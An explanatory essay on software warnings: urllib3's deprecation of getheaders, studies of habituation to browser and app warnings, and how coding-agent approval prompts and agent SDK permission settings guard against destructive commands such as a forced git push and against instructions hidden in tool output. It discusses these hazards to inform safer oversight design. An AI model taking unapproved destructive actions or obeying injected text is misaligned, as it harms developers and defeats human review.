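urllib3 is a Python library for sending requests over the web. Its `getheaders()` method returns the headers of a server's reply, and its maintainers want developers to use `headers` instead. A maintainer can announce this by putting `warnings.warn(message, DeprecationWarning, stacklevel=2)` inside the old method. The documentation page Python's *warnings* explains that `stacklevel=2` makes the warning refer to the line that called the method. Without that argument, Python would attribute the warning to urllib3 itself, which is an imported module, and hide it even from someone whose own script made the call.

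Python compares each warning with a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. The first rule, `default::DeprecationWarning:__main__`, shows deprecation warnings from `__main__`, Python's name for the code that the user ran directly. The second, `ignore::DeprecationWarning`, hides all other deprecation warnings.

| Situation | Source of the call | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
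| A script calls `getheaders()` | `__main__` | Show warnings from `__main__` | Python prints the warning |
| An application uses a library that calls `getheaders()` | The library's module | Ignore other deprecation warnings | Nothing appears |
| The library's authors run their tests with `unittest` | The library's module | Show all warnings | Python prints the warning if a test runs the line |

The script's author sees the deprecation warning once for the line that triggers it, even if that line runs a thousand times in a loop, and can fix the line immediately.

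In the application, the second rule hides the warning. Python's maintainers intended this for the application's users, who can't edit the library. But the library's developers also miss the warning when they test their library in an application. A developer who moves part of a script into a second file, such as `helpers.py`, stops seeing deprecation warnings from that code too, because Python then treats it as an imported module. The rules depend on where the code is, which only roughly indicates whether the person running it can change it.

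A library's developers therefore see the warning mainly through tests, which can miss it. Coghlan noted in 2017 that `unittest` did not report deprecation warnings from code that runs during module import or from tests that start a separate Python process. Tests also can't trigger warnings in code they don't run.

### Three days without `getheaders()`

urllib3's maintainers removed `getheaders()` and the similar method `getheader()` in December 2025, then restored both three days later. Accounts of how much notice they gave differ. In a newsletter, Larson, in *Deprecations via warnings don't work for Python libraries*, described more than three years of warnings from one of Python's three most downloaded packages. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Larson's article, dated the deprecation to April 2023, which would make it about two years and seven months. The release notes, in urllib3's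 *Changelog* (2026), explain the difference, since the maintainers announced the deprecation in two separate versions.

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | 1.26.13 | Maintainers deprecate both methods |
| 26 April 2023 | 2.0.0 | They list the deprecation again and plan removal in 2.1.0 |
| 13 November 2023 | 2.1.0 | Both methods remain |
| 5 December 2025 | 2.6.0 | Maintainers remove both methods |
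| 8 December 2025 | 2.6.1 | They restore both methods |

The missed deadline may have weakened the warning. urllib3's *v2.0 Migration Guide* asked developers to take the warnings seriously because the old features would stop working in version 2.1.0. Developers who saw this and did nothing would have found that the methods still worked in 2.1.0 and the next four feature releases. A later edition of the guide still named 2.1.0 in its text, although its sample warning named 2.6.0.

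The removal broke the Python clients for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, and Fastly, a web-delivery company. In the discussion of a proposed repair, franck-ada's *Fix* (2025), one user described trying to delete a Kubernetes setting that didn't exist. The client should have reported that the setting was missing, but it failed while preparing that report, and the user got a message that an object had no attribute `getheaders`. The user had already corrected the call in one file but had to correct another in the error-handling code.

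Tests can easily miss a call in error-handling code, because it runs only after something else has gone wrong. In *Openapi-generator generates code with urrlib3 getheaders()*, potiuk reported the same kind of call in the Python client for Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. The call came from OpenAPI Generator, a program that writes client libraries from a description of a web API, so nobody on the Airflow project had typed it. Anyone who saw a warning during a test would have had to patch the generated code or persuade another project to change its generator.

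The Kubernetes client had the same difficulty. Replacing `getheaders()` with `headers` is quick, but a maintainer pointed out that the generator would overwrite a manual edit at the next release. The client used generator version 4.3.0, from March 2020. In November 2022, the month of the first urllib3 deprecation, spacether (2022) opened an issue about moving to version 6.2.1, but the issue went stale and closed. In January 2026, Finucane (2026), in *Remove use of deprecated urllib3 functionality*, offered a patch but described updating the generator as the proper solution and "a much larger change". Finucane then withdrew the patch in favour of that update. Finucane's *Bump openapi-generator to v6.6.0* (2026) updated the generator one version at a time, which took 16 commits (separately recorded changes).

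Larson concluded that `DeprecationWarning` "does not work for deprecating APIs, at least for Python libraries". The default filter is a plausible reason, but it doesn't fully explain what happened at Kubernetes. Someone had reported the deprecation to the project in an issue titled "getheaders is deprecated in urllib3 >= 2.0.0". The issue's number was about 200 lower than that of the fix proposed in December 2025, so the report came well before then. Even so, the project still had the old call when urllib3's maintainers removed the method.

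The case also can't show what share of developers acted on the warning. Projects that stopped using `getheaders()` in time had no reason to complain in December 2025, so the public discussion mostly records the failures.

Version 2.6.0 also fixed two vulnerabilities that potiuk described as rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity. For three days, a project that needed `getheaders()` had to change its code to install these fixes without breaking its client. Limiting the permitted versions of urllib3 protects a project from such breakage but can delay security fixes. In *Automated release of 34.1.1*, stephenfin proposed a Kubernetes client release without that limit, so that users could install a version of urllib3 with an earlier security fix.

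### Showing the warning to everyone

urllib3's maintainers responded by making the warning more visible. In version 2.7.0, released on 7 May 2026, they replaced `DeprecationWarning` with `FutureWarning` and postponed the removals to version 3.0, according to urllib3's changelog. Python's default rules don't hide a `FutureWarning`, so the message now also appears when an application uses a library that calls `getheaders()`.

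Some scientific packages had made the same choice years earlier. Antoine Pitrou (2021) explained on a Python mailing list that these packages' users were often not professional developers and didn't know they needed to change anything. These users write their own code, so a visible warning can help them directly.

Coghlan had suggested that libraries instead create a custom type of warning based on `DeprecationWarning`. This would not have solved urllib3's problem, because Python's rule for ignoring deprecation warnings also covers types based on `DeprecationWarning`. The custom warning would still be hidden when an imported module made the call, but developers could write a rule to show that library's warnings without showing other libraries' warnings.

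`FutureWarning` has the disadvantage of bringing back the `devtool` problem. In the forum discussion *Should deprecation warnings be re-enabled for all code by default?*, one participant argued that ordinary users have a stake in these warnings because their programs will eventually break, and that they can file bug reports. The participant listed four recent reports and fixes for programs that crashed under Python 3.10, which no longer converts decimal numbers to whole numbers automatically in some situations. Earlier versions warned about this, but the default filter hid the warnings.

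A maintainer of pip, Python's package installer, replied by running pip with all warnings switched on, and two appeared. The maintainers already planned to deal with the cause of the first, so they would have learned nothing new from a user's report. The second came from a component of Python itself, which the pip team couldn't fix. The maintainer had also reported warnings in other people's software and waited a long time for a response, while the extra output caused problems for automated scripts that didn't expect it.

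Showing each message only once, as the first participant proposed, would reduce the nuisance but wouldn't make users any more able to fix the code. Their bug reports might pressure maintainers, but the Kubernetes client's maintainers already had a report about `getheaders()`.

Users could also see warnings when they install a package, but participants in *Mitigating python deprecation message frustrations* objected strongly. The installer has no information about which functions a program will call, so it would have to list every deprecation in every package it installs. One participant also asked why anyone would read the installer's output.

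### Showing the warning to the right developers

A test runner is a better place for these warnings because the people who run a project's tests can usually edit its code. The urllib3 guide explained how to turn on warnings during tests and noted that pytest, a popular test runner, prints them automatically. Willison quotes the developer James Bennett, who encourages teams to run tests with the option `-Wonce::DeprecationWarning`, which prints each distinct message only once.

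Python's `once` action keeps the output short but doesn't show how much work remains. If a project calls `getheaders()` on 40 different lines, `once` prints a single message for all of them, whereas the `default` action prints one for each line. One message is enough for a developer who then searches the whole project for the method's name, but a developer who changes only the reported line will get another warning at the next test run and may need 40 runs to finish.

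Teams can also turn these warnings into errors, as they can with compiler warnings. In the exchange with Pitrou, Victor Stinner described automated tests that always install the newest versions of other packages and fail when one of them has a new warning. The faulty call may be in a package that the team doesn't control.

PEP 702 introduced a marker that can reveal deprecated calls before anyone runs them. A maintainer writes `@deprecated("Use headers instead")` above the old method. Type checkers, which work out what kind of value each variable holds without running the code, then report code that uses the method. An editor with a type checker can show the message as the developer types. Type checking could find a call in error-handling code that no test reaches, a problem Coghlan had left to researchers in 2017. By default, the marker also produces an ordinary warning when the program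 runs.

The marker is built into Python only from version 3.13. Okken pointed out that many libraries will have to wait to use the built-in version until about October 2028, when they can drop support for older Python versions. Maintainers can get the marker sooner by adding the `typing_extensions` package, but then they have another dependency to manage.

The type checker must also infer that a variable holds a urllib3 response. In the generated code that potiuk quoted, `http_resp` has no declared type, so a checker would probably not report `http_resp.getheaders()`. A marker in urllib3 therefore helps most where developers declare types and run a checker, and least in old generated code like the Kubernetes client.

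### Breaking old code on purpose

urllib3's maintainers could also have made the removal less surprising by putting it in a major release. Many projects change the first part of a version number when they make incompatible changes, so developers expect an update from 2.5 to 2.6 to be safe. urllib3's own guide advised packages to accept any version from 1.26 up to, but not including, 3. A project that followed this advice could receive version 2.6.0 automatically. If the maintainers had saved the removal for version 3.0, the same limit would have kept the project on a version with `getheaders()`.

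More frequent major releases would spread the work of upgrading over smaller steps, and developers might take deadlines more seriously if maintainers regularly kept to them. But some packages would fall behind at each step. A Python environment can hold only one version of urllib3, so a package that rejects the new version forces everything installed alongside it to use an old one. When urllib3's maintainers stopped supporting version 1.26, Amazon's library botocore still required it on Python 3.9 and earlier. People using botocore on those Python versions could no longer get security fixes for urllib3.

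*Deprecate Like You Mean It*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, satirically proposed that deprecated functions should occasionally return the wrong answer. A few months after deprecation, a function would do so once in every million calls, then once in 10,000, and eventually every second time. A program that made 50,000 calls a day would get a wrong answer about every 20 days at first, and then five a day. The serious point behind the satire is that developers have little incentive to act on a warning, because ignoring it causes no immediate problems until the function is removed, when they all arrive at once.

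The post recommends leaving the old functions in place. It ranks signs and warnings, wherever they appear, among the weakest ways to change behaviour. The Kubernetes issue supports this view, as does the example of the Java developers who left deprecated calls in place despite notices in their editors and compilers. But the urllib3 case is a poor test of visible warnings, because Python hid the message from most people whose programs depended on the old methods.

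The switch to `FutureWarning` may provide better evidence when version 3.0 removes the methods. If few projects break, the warning's visibility won't be the only possible explanation, because the failures of December 2025 also alerted developers to the problem and gave them extra time to fix it.

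## What repetition does: browser warnings and coding-agent approval prompts

People usually see a warning more often when it is made more visible. urllib3's switch to `FutureWarning` shows the message to users who never saw the old one, and many of them will see it again the next day. The participants in the PyCrypto experiment were all seeing the warning for the first time, so the experiment can't show the effect of repetition. Most research on repetition comes from web browsers and phones. It has become relevant to developers partly because of coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands. Many agents show an approval prompt before an action, and a developer may answer dozens of these in a day.

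People can become habituated to a repeated warning without noticing, or they can decide after some thought that it isn't worth heeding. Habituation is hard to measure because people click the same button in both cases.

### Familiar-looking warnings

In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong tested browser warnings about phishing, in which a fake website imitates a trusted one to collect personal information. The 60 participants, who thought the study was about online shopping, used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, the researchers sent an email that imitated the shop and said the order would be cancelled unless the participant followed a link. The link led to a fake login page, where the browser showed one of three warnings or none.

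| Warning | Participants | Followed a link | Entered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning was no better than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who had started typing by then dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the login form.

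Both active warnings blocked the page until the participant made a choice, but nearly half the people who saw Internet Explorer's version ignored it. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 20% of the Firefox group. Many had probably seen a different warning, since Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired security certificates, which are often harmless. One participant said it looked like warnings at work "which I know to ignore". Across the study, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it and more likely to ignore it.

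Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because four Firefox users also recognised their warning and all four obeyed it. The Internet Explorer users had learned that pages of that kind were usually false alarms, and they assumed a more serious warning was one too. Egelman and colleagues therefore recommend making severe warnings look different from minor ones. Their groups were small, though. Participants also used the browser they already had at home, so the Firefox users may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

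### Why a click doesn't prove habituation

Laboratory studies of browser warnings had given security researchers a low opinion of users. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that opinion using 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics. They calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people bypassed.

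| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the genuine website. The cause may be an attacker on the network, but it is often a mistake by the website's owner.

People heeded most warnings of five of the six kinds. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which they bypassed 70.2% of the time. Habituation seems a likely explanation, but some people may have bypassed the warning because they knew the site was safe, and the browser's statistics don't record why people clicked.

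The bypass rate also depends on whether the browser remembers a person's decision. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who encounters two websites with faulty certificates, leaves one immediately and visits the other nine times. Firefox remembers the decision about the second site, so it shows two warnings and the person bypasses one, a rate of 50%. Chrome at that time showed the warning at every visit, so the same behaviour would have produced ten warnings and nine bypasses, a rate of 90%.

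Chrome also prevented users from bypassing certificate warnings on some important sites, including PayPal and Google's own. The comparison excluded these warnings, although users would probably have heeded many of them. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Comparing different errors within Chrome gives stronger evidence of habituation. The most common error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of certificate warnings. People bypassed 81.8% of these, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of warnings. People bypassed 57.4% of these and took longer to do so, with half the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds.

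People therefore dismissed the common error faster and more often, which is consistent with habituation. But regular visitors to a site may also click quickly because they expect the error and decided long ago how to respond. A site with an unrecognised issuer causes the error at every visit, whereas an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked last week.

Malkin and Egelman surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they encountered real warnings (*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, 2018). Users' reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, was dominant. This is good evidence that people often have reasons for their clicks, but weaker evidence against habituation, because people can't easily tell that they are paying less attention than they used to.

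One of Akhawe and Felt's findings suggests that developers may not be more careful than other users. Firefox users on Linux, a system popular with programmers, bypassed 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's experimental daily version bypassed 54.8% of malware warnings. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the researchers only assumed that these users had more technical skill.

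### A redesign that kept its effect

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new design, which used plain language, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The team tested the changes on users of Chrome's pre-release versions, with more than 4,000 warnings for each design.

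The new text in the old layout raised adherence only from 30.9% to 32.1%. Adding the new layout raised it to 58.3%. In a separate survey, 49.2% of people who saw the new text understood that the danger was someone reading their email, rather than malware, compared with 37.7% for the old text. The question had only two answers, so guessing would have given about 50%. The new layout led more people to make the safe choice without teaching them much about the risk.

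A new design may work only because it is new. Felt and colleagues checked for this by tracking adherence after the warning's general release in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% around the end of the year, so novelty alone is an unlikely explanation. But most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so most would have seen the new design no more than about five times by January. The result is encouraging for rare warnings but provides very little evidence about a message that appears 50 times a day.

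### Attention over a working week

Brain scans can detect a change in attention that people don't report. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later viewings. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, held people's attention better.

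In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether attention returns after a rest by scanning 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants viewed 260 images for three seconds each while an eye tracker counted their fixations. The images included 20 warnings that appeared four times a day without changing, and another 20 that appeared four times a day with a different alteration each time, such as a red background or a jiggling movement. The rest were ordinary software screens, some of them new each day, which let the researchers distinguish habituation from tiredness.

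Participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations per image with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 fewer on the fourth viewing of the day than on the first. Overnight they recovered 0.37 of a fixation on average, about half of the day's decline. The average therefore fell from 9.1 fixations per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. The brain scans showed a similar partial recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

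Changing the warning's appearance reduced the drop in eye fixations with each repetition by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.20. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) had already reported, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, that this advantage lasted throughout the five-day experiment. Changing the warnings did not improve overnight recovery, so the benefit came from slowing the decline.

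People who look less at a warning they recognise may still respond correctly, just as drivers can obey a stop sign without studying it. The people in the scanner only rated how serious each warning was, so the experiment couldn't show whether their behaviour would have changed too.

### Three weeks of app permissions

In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured the behaviour of students using their own Android phones. They built an app store and told participants it belonged to someone else. On each of 15 weekdays, the students chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install and rank. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

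The instructions prohibited any app that asked to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record through the microphone at any time, or sell browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started. This makes the results much easier to interpret than Chrome's click-through rates, because anyone who installed a prohibited app was breaking a rule they had recently shown they knew.

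The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. About 37% of the warnings included a prohibited permission.

| Appearance of the warning | Prohibited apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed each time | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with a fixed appearance reduced the odds of rejecting a prohibited app by about 2.7%. Compounded over the 71 warnings the average student saw in three weeks, this would lower starting odds of 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, a rejection rate of about 54%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, though this estimate was imprecise.

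Habituation isn't the only possible cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a prohibited app, so they may have learned that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for both groups, yet the students with changing warnings rejected far more of the prohibited apps. That reply is convincing about the 21-point difference between the groups at the end, but it doesn't explain why the rejection rate also fell among students with changing warnings, from 87% to 76%. They may have got used to the changes or concluded that the store was harmless.

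To keep the warnings fresh, the researchers made 16 versions, half of them animated, and rotated them in sets of four, with a new set every four days. The experiment doesn't show how long 16 versions would keep working for someone who uses the same software for years.

### Making people look at the important part

A warning can also change in one crucial detail while its overall appearance stays the same. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested "attractors", changes to a dialog box that draw attention to the most important information. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily prevented the user from choosing the risky option.

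One of their experiments had people respond to the same dialog repeatedly, then changed its text. Only 14% of users noticed the change immediately, according to Vance and colleagues' review. In a 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often the dialog appeared. More frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed immediately to about a third. These artificial tasks packed many repetitions into a short time, so the percentages won't carry over to daily work, but they show that people can answer a dialog many times without taking in what it says.

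Felt and colleagues report that Bravo-Lillo's group improved people's decisions about installing software by adding small hurdles to the dialogs. But extra clicks alone may achieve little. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to continue, then click as many times as needed.

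An extra step before a risky action should work better if people have to read something to complete it. For example, GitHub makes users type a repository's name before they can delete the repository. Typing the name gives them a chance to notice that they're about to delete the wrong one, which a second "OK" button wouldn't.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and publish the result. The agent asks for permission to run the tests, edit a file, run the tests again and execute `git push origin main`, which sends the new code to the team's shared repository. The developer approves all four requests. The next week, after a similar series of requests, the agent asks to execute `git push --force origin main`, which can overwrite changes that colleagues have made in the meantime. The box and buttons look the same as before, and only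 the added `--force` distinguishes the command from the earlier one.

An approval prompt is an active warning, so the developer can't overlook it the way people overlooked Internet Explorer's passive box. But it shares most of the features that caused trouble in the browser studies. It appears often, it nearly always looks the same, and serious requests resemble trivial ones. The developer also asked for the work and wants it finished.

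None of the browser or phone experiments tested approval prompts, and developers probably respond to those differently. Developers understand shell commands better than most people understand certificates, so they should find it easier to recognise a dangerous request if they read it. However, the students in the app experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, or 71 in three weeks. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would reach that total on the second day. The students' rate of decline can't be applied to developers, but developers probably show some decline too.

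The most important difference between browser warnings and approval prompts is why they appear. A browser shows a malware warning because the page is on a list of suspected sites, and the list is nearly always right, so the ideal click-through rate is close to 0%. A coding agent asks for permission because a type of action could be harmful, whether or not this particular action is. If the agent is competent, almost all of its requests are fine, and the ideal approval rate is close to 100%. We should therefore expect a very high approval rate whether developers read every prompt or none.

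### One dangerous prompt in a thousand

The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully developers review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous. A developer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%. A developer who reads every request, rejects the dangerous one and mistakenly rejects ten safe ones has a rate of 98.9%.

| | Approves everything | Reads every request |
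|---|---|---|
| Safe requests approved | 999 of 999 | 989 of 999 |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 98.9% |
| Correct decisions | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer who approves everything makes the right decision 99.9% of the time but stops no dangerous requests. Judged by the share of right decisions, this developer does better than the one who prevented the accident. The useful measure is the share of dangerous requests that people stop, but measuring it takes a lot of data. At the same rate, researchers would need about 20,000 prompts to observe 20 dangerous ones.

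Researchers could instead plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, much as Vance and colleagues planted prohibited permissions. They would have to keep the imitations rare, because people who see a prohibited permission in 37% of warnings have good reason to keep reading, while a developer who sees a dangerous command once in 1,000 prompts has much less reason to.

When dangerous requests are rare, developers may also conclude from experience that approving requests without reading them is safe. If each request independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the probability of meeting no dangerous request among 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most developers who approved their first 500 requests without reading them would therefore have had no trouble.

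### Is it careless to approve everything?

Whether it is worth reading every approval request depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose reading a request properly takes ten seconds, and a developer who reads them all catches half of the dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer has to read 2,000 requests to prevent one accident, which takes about five and a half hours. That is well worth it if the typical accident destroys 40 hours of colleagues' work, but a waste of time if it deletes a folder that the agent can rebuild in five minutes.

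A sensible developer would therefore read only the requests that deserve attention, but they can't tell which those are without reading them all, at least when every prompt looks the same. They have to either read everything, which takes a lot of effort, or read nothing. Approving everything can then be reasonable, though less so if other people will suffer most of the harm, as with the encrypted medical answers.

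This defence covers only developers who have decided not to read the warnings, but habituation can also affect those who intend to read them. The students in the app experiment knew which permissions to refuse and had been told they might lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw the unchanging warning still installed 45% of the prohibited apps they selected. A company that depends on approval prompts for safety can tell its developers to be more careful, but the evidence gives little reason to think this would keep working for long.

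### Asking less often

Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of warnings people see. One way for makers of coding agents to do this is to let the developer approve a type of command permanently, much as Firefox remembers an exception for a website. The developer in the example might allow the agent to run the tests without asking again. But such a rule can be too broad. Permission for every command beginning with `git push` would also cover `git push --force`, just as a suppression for a whole file can hide warnings about code added later.

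Another method is a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. The agent can then work inside those limits without asking, because the system blocks it from doing damage elsewhere. Suppose a sandbox makes 900 of the 1,000 requests unnecessary, and the dangerous request is among the remaining 100. The developer can then read all the prompts in 17 minutes instead of almost three hours, and one prompt in 100 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

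The example favours sandboxes because the dangerous request falls outside the sandbox's limits. An agent can also do harm within those limits, for instance by deleting a day's unsaved changes in the project folder, and it would now do so without a prompt. A developer who approved every prompt anyway loses nothing, but one who read them carefully loses a chance to object, so the project also needs backups.

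Some developers turn approval prompts off and watch the agent work instead. They may be paying more attention than someone who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds, so the share of developers who use automatic approval is a poor measure of how many have stopped supervising. Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes editing the wrong files, but a forced push may finish before the developer has read the command.

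Prompts are best reserved for the few requests that can do serious and lasting harm, and they should look different from everything else the developer approves. Before a forced push, the agent could show the commits that would disappear and ask the developer to type the branch name. That would be tiresome 50 times a day, but a developer who sees it twice a month has little chance to get used to it.

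## Where agent SDKs put their cautions

An agent SDK is a library for building programs in which a language model chooses and runs tools. One such program might read a bug report, edit the code and run the tests. The developer decides which of these actions require approval, often by copying a few settings from the SDK's first example. Everyone who runs the program gets those settings, including people who never see the documentation.

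Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and LangChain (whose open-source library connects models to other software) mostly warn about the same hazards in their agent SDKs. The model may write a destructive command, the program may take an action nobody approved, or the model may follow instructions hidden in text that a tool returned. The companies put these cautions in different places, and some also make their examples safe enough to need little warning. They revise this documentation often, so the date of each version matters.

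### Running commands

Suppose a developer wants an agent to run a project's tests and fix whatever fails. The agent needs a shell tool, which executes commands the model writes. `pytest` is usually harmless, but the tool would also execute `rm -rf reports`, which deletes a folder. On the developer's own computer, both commands run with the developer's permissions.

Anthropic's *Quickstart* for the Claude Agent SDK introduces shell commands in a short snippet that adds `"Bash"` to a list of tools the agent can use without asking. It then suggests a prompt for writing and running tests. The snippet has no caution beside it, and the eight links under "Next steps" don't include Anthropic's guide to secure deployment.

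OpenAI puts a warning above the first example in its guide to the shell tool, advising developers to sandbox commands, restrict them where possible and keep logs. The Google Maps study suggests that developers find advice sooner in that position. But the example below the warning runs in a container (an isolated environment) on OpenAI's servers, with no network access by default, so a developer who copies it has already followed the main advice.

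Developers who run the commands on their own computers need the warning more. OpenAI's *Shell*, an earlier version of the guide with examples for GPT-5.5, covers this option much further down, in a section with no caution. The warning is beside the first example, and the link to the later section is above it, so anyone who follows the link skips the advice to use a sandbox.

As of April 2026, *Tools*, in OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation, had no caution beside its two shell examples, but neither could do much harm as written. One used a hosted container with the network disabled. The other was for local commands and had a placeholder function, `run_shell`, that returned "shell output" without executing anything. The danger arises when developers replace the placeholder with code that runs the command, as they must. OpenAI can't put a warning beside code that developers write themselves, but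 it could put a comment inside the placeholder.

Microsoft's *agent-framework-tools* (2026) opens with an example that runs commands directly on the developer's computer, but only after someone approves them. A safety section shortly afterwards explains that the tool "is not a sandbox". LangChain puts a warning much like OpenAI's in the section on its shell tool, before the list of uses.

Google requires developers to create a sandbox before using one of the code-execution tools in its Agent Development Kit (ADK). ADK can also run code without a sandbox through a class called `UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor`, which a guide from Tessl marks as suitable only for development. The equivalent setting in LangChain's shell tool has a neutral name, `HostExecutionPolicy`. LangChain explains in the code's documentation that the setting gives full access to the computer and is best where a container already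 isolates the agent, but a colleague who sees only the name wouldn't learn this.

| Documentation | Date | Caution about running commands | What the example does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | On the security page, none beside the snippet | Runs almost any command without approval |
| OpenAI, shell guide | Late 2026 | Above the first example | Runs commands in a hosted container with no network |
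| OpenAI, Agents SDK | April 2026 | None beside the examples | Uses a hosted container or a harmless placeholder |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | Below the first example and in an argument name | Runs commands on the computer after approval |
| LangChain | Undated | In the tool's own section | Leaves the developer to supply the code that runs commands |
| Tessl, on Google's ADK | Undated | In a class name, a heading and a comment | Runs code locally without a sandbox |

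### Acting without approval

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes agents that can issue refunds and modify databases. A sandbox gives little protection against a mistaken refund, because the agent needs access to the payment system to issue any refund. The developer has to decide which refunds a person should approve.

According to Anthropic, its SDK by default denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or supplied a way to ask someone. The first example in the quickstart loosens this default by setting `allowed_tools=["Read", "Edit", "Glob"]` and `permission_mode="acceptEdits"`.

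The first setting lists only the tools that the SDK approves automatically, though a reader could easily take it for a complete list of what the agent can do. The agent still has other tools, including the shell, and the second setting determines which of their actions need approval. A comment in the code describes `acceptEdits` as automatic approval for file edits, but the mode also approves commands such as `rm` and `mv` inside the working folder. Under these rules, the agent in the quickstart could delete `utils.py`, the file it is supposed to fix, without anyone's approval.

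The permissions hardly matter in the tutorial, where the folder is new and holds only a practice file. But if a developer copies the settings into a real project, the same permissions apply to that project's files.

Anthropic could make the example safer by changing one word, setting the mode to `dontAsk`. It recommends this mode for tightly restricted agents because it denies nearly every action that would otherwise produce a prompt. The list already approves `Edit`, so the agent should still be able to repair the file, but the SDK would block `rm`. A bad edit could still ruin the file, so a developer would need a backup either way.

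Developers who want to review actions can supply a function called `canUseTool`, which the SDK runs when an action needs a decision. If a developer writes one that asks before every shell command, then copies the quickstart's list with `"Bash"` in it, the list approves most shell commands before the function can run, so the function never asks about them. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning that names the entry responsible. The warning appears when the program starts, before any damage, but it appears only once and blocks nothing. It also doesn't appear for `acceptEdits`, the mode in the first example.

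Anthropic reserves its strongest cautions for `bypassPermissions`, a mode that approves almost everything. The mode's description includes "Use with extreme caution", and a related TypeScript option is called `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions`. On Linux and macOS, the SDK won't start in this mode from an administrator account unless it detects a sandbox. Anthropic also warns on the same page that `allowed_tools=["Read"]` doesn't limit the mode to reading files.

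Many agents also use tools from other suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. In Anthropic's SDK, the pattern `mcp__puppeteer__*` approves every tool from a server called "puppeteer". The SDK ignores the broader pattern `mcp__*`, which would cover every server. A developer who writes the broader pattern therefore gives the agent too little permission rather than too much, and will probably notice when the SDK denies an action.

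OpenAI uses a table on a page about choosing controls to recommend human approval before cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. Developers turn on approval for each tool with the `needsApproval` setting. OpenAI demonstrates this setting with a tool that looks up the weather, an example that shows developers how to write the setting but gives them little idea of when they need it.

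Microsoft requires approval for the shell tool by default. In March, Microsoft (2026) also published an example with `approval_mode="always_require"` directly above the function that executes commands. Anyone who copies that function is likely to copy the requirement too.

In the opening example for Microsoft's newer tool, the SDK requests approval before it runs the command, but the example has no code for answering the request. A developer who copies the example must write that code or turn approval off, and turning it off takes less work.

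| Documentation | Date | Caution about missing approval | What the example does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | Beside the riskiest mode, in an argument name and in a run-time message | Approves edits and some file commands automatically |
| OpenAI | Undated | On a page about choosing controls | Adds an approval check to a weather tool |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | In the safety section and an argument name | Requires approval but has no code for giving it |

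### Trusting text that tools return

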